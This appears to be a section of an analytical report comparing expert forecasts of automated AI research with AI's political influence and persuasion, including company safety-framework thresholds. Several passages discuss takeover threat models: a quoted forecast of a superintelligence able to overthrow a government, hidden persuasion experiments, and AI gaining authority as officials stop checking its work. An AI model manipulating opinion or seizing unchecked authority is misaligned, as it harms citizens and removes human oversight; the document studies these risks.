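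TasteVal supports this, since models beat the experts there by combining published techniques. The comparison is weak because a new training method can't be checked as easily or as conclusively as a formal proof. For instance, the agents in Epoch AI's test failed to match one recent human method.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This is mainly because he sees too little evidence that better AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips and data. He puts the chance of such acceleration in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts it above 50% and thinks AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would soon disappear once research was automated.

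The two men disagree less than their dates suggest, because full automation is a much broader milestone than automated AI research. Someone could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027 and still share Erdil's doubts about what happens next. Existing estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain to show that either man is wrong. Other forecasters fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

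Christiano is unusual in making a forecast about governments. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary in which Christiano gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In this forecast, AI becomes extremely capable before it threatens the state. The forecast does not address whether weaker systems will already have gained influence by persuading voters or advising ministers.

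### How much these forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, the AI Futures Project thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

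A single report moved the group from behind its own schedule to ahead of it, and much of the basis for that report remains secret. It is reasonable to change a forecast in response to important evidence, but a correction to METR's estimate could move this one back.

Short-term accuracy doesn't yet show which forecasters to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, but too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The error about public attention is a small reason for caution about political forecasts, since people who can predict test scores may be worse at predicting how society will react to them.

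### Altman's prediction about persuasion

In October 2023 Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. He gave no dates and didn't define either ability, so his prediction is hard to check.

On a generous reading, he was right about the order, since AI was already more persuasive than champion debaters by May 2026, when no system was superhuman at everything. But AI only tied with those debaters at human speed, so on a stricter reading the first half of his prediction has not come true.

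The "well before" part of the prediction is also in doubt, because the gap between the two abilities could be less than two years if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Persuasion also wasn't unusually early, since AI reached a superhuman level at some well-defined problems in mathematics and programming at around the same time. The prediction may therefore partly reflect that any single skill is likely to come before all of them together.

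The strange outcomes have mostly not appeared. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. This is consistent with the field experiment in which eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed opinions. But Altman predicted a capability, and he could be right even if few people ever argue at length with a chatbot.

His prediction also compares persuasion with general intelligence, not with AI research. An AI could become a superhuman researcher while still mediocre at many other jobs, so persuasion could arrive years before general intelligence but after automated research.

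### What companies treat as a threshold

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions each ability requires. The table paraphrases the three companies' 2025 versions.

| Company | AI research | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No tracked category |
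| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower level: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Higher level: two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level for AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Changing beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result |

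All three companies set thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research, but at different levels. Google DeepMind's automation level is close to human-level AI research as defined here, including the condition about cost. OpenAI's "High" level requires only a good assistant. Anthropic's higher level is based on the pace of progress, which could double while people still did part of the work. The companies therefore don't assume that the danger begins only when AI can replace every researcher.

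OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in that category. It dropped the category in April 2025, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new criteria prioritised harms that are severe, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A slow change in public opinion fits these criteria poorly, even if it is large. The decision therefore shows which harms OpenAI thought its framework should cover, but is poor evidence that the company expected persuasive AI to arrive late.

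Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to its framework. Its threshold requires large, systematic changes in people's behaviour as well as their beliefs, which is much more than a measurable effect in an experiment. The company reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for an AI that gains authority because officials stop checking its work. A test of the model can't detect that kind of influence because it depends too much on the officials.

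In June 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "High" on research. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled. This is close to the pace in Anthropic's higher level, but it doesn't show that the company crossed that level, because the two measures differ. METR used a benchmark index and compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's level is based on training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and uses the average from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline.

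### The question few surveys ask

Experts have said more about AI research than about politics, and rarely in a form that lets the two be compared. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how much concern various political harms deserved, but not when AI would cause them. More than half of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for misinformation and for authoritarian control. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to allowing a comparison because it includes a dated political forecast. Its median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who expected more authoritarianism mostly pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, which rulers would control.

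In that forecast, political change depends on rapid AI progress, so it doesn't show whether the experts expect AI to gain political influence before it automates research. A survey could compare the two directly by asking the same people when AI will be able to replace a leading company's researchers and when, for example, a national government will routinely adopt AI's recommendations without an official checking them. The respondents would need to include civil servants and campaign staff, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of how quickly a ministry gives up control.
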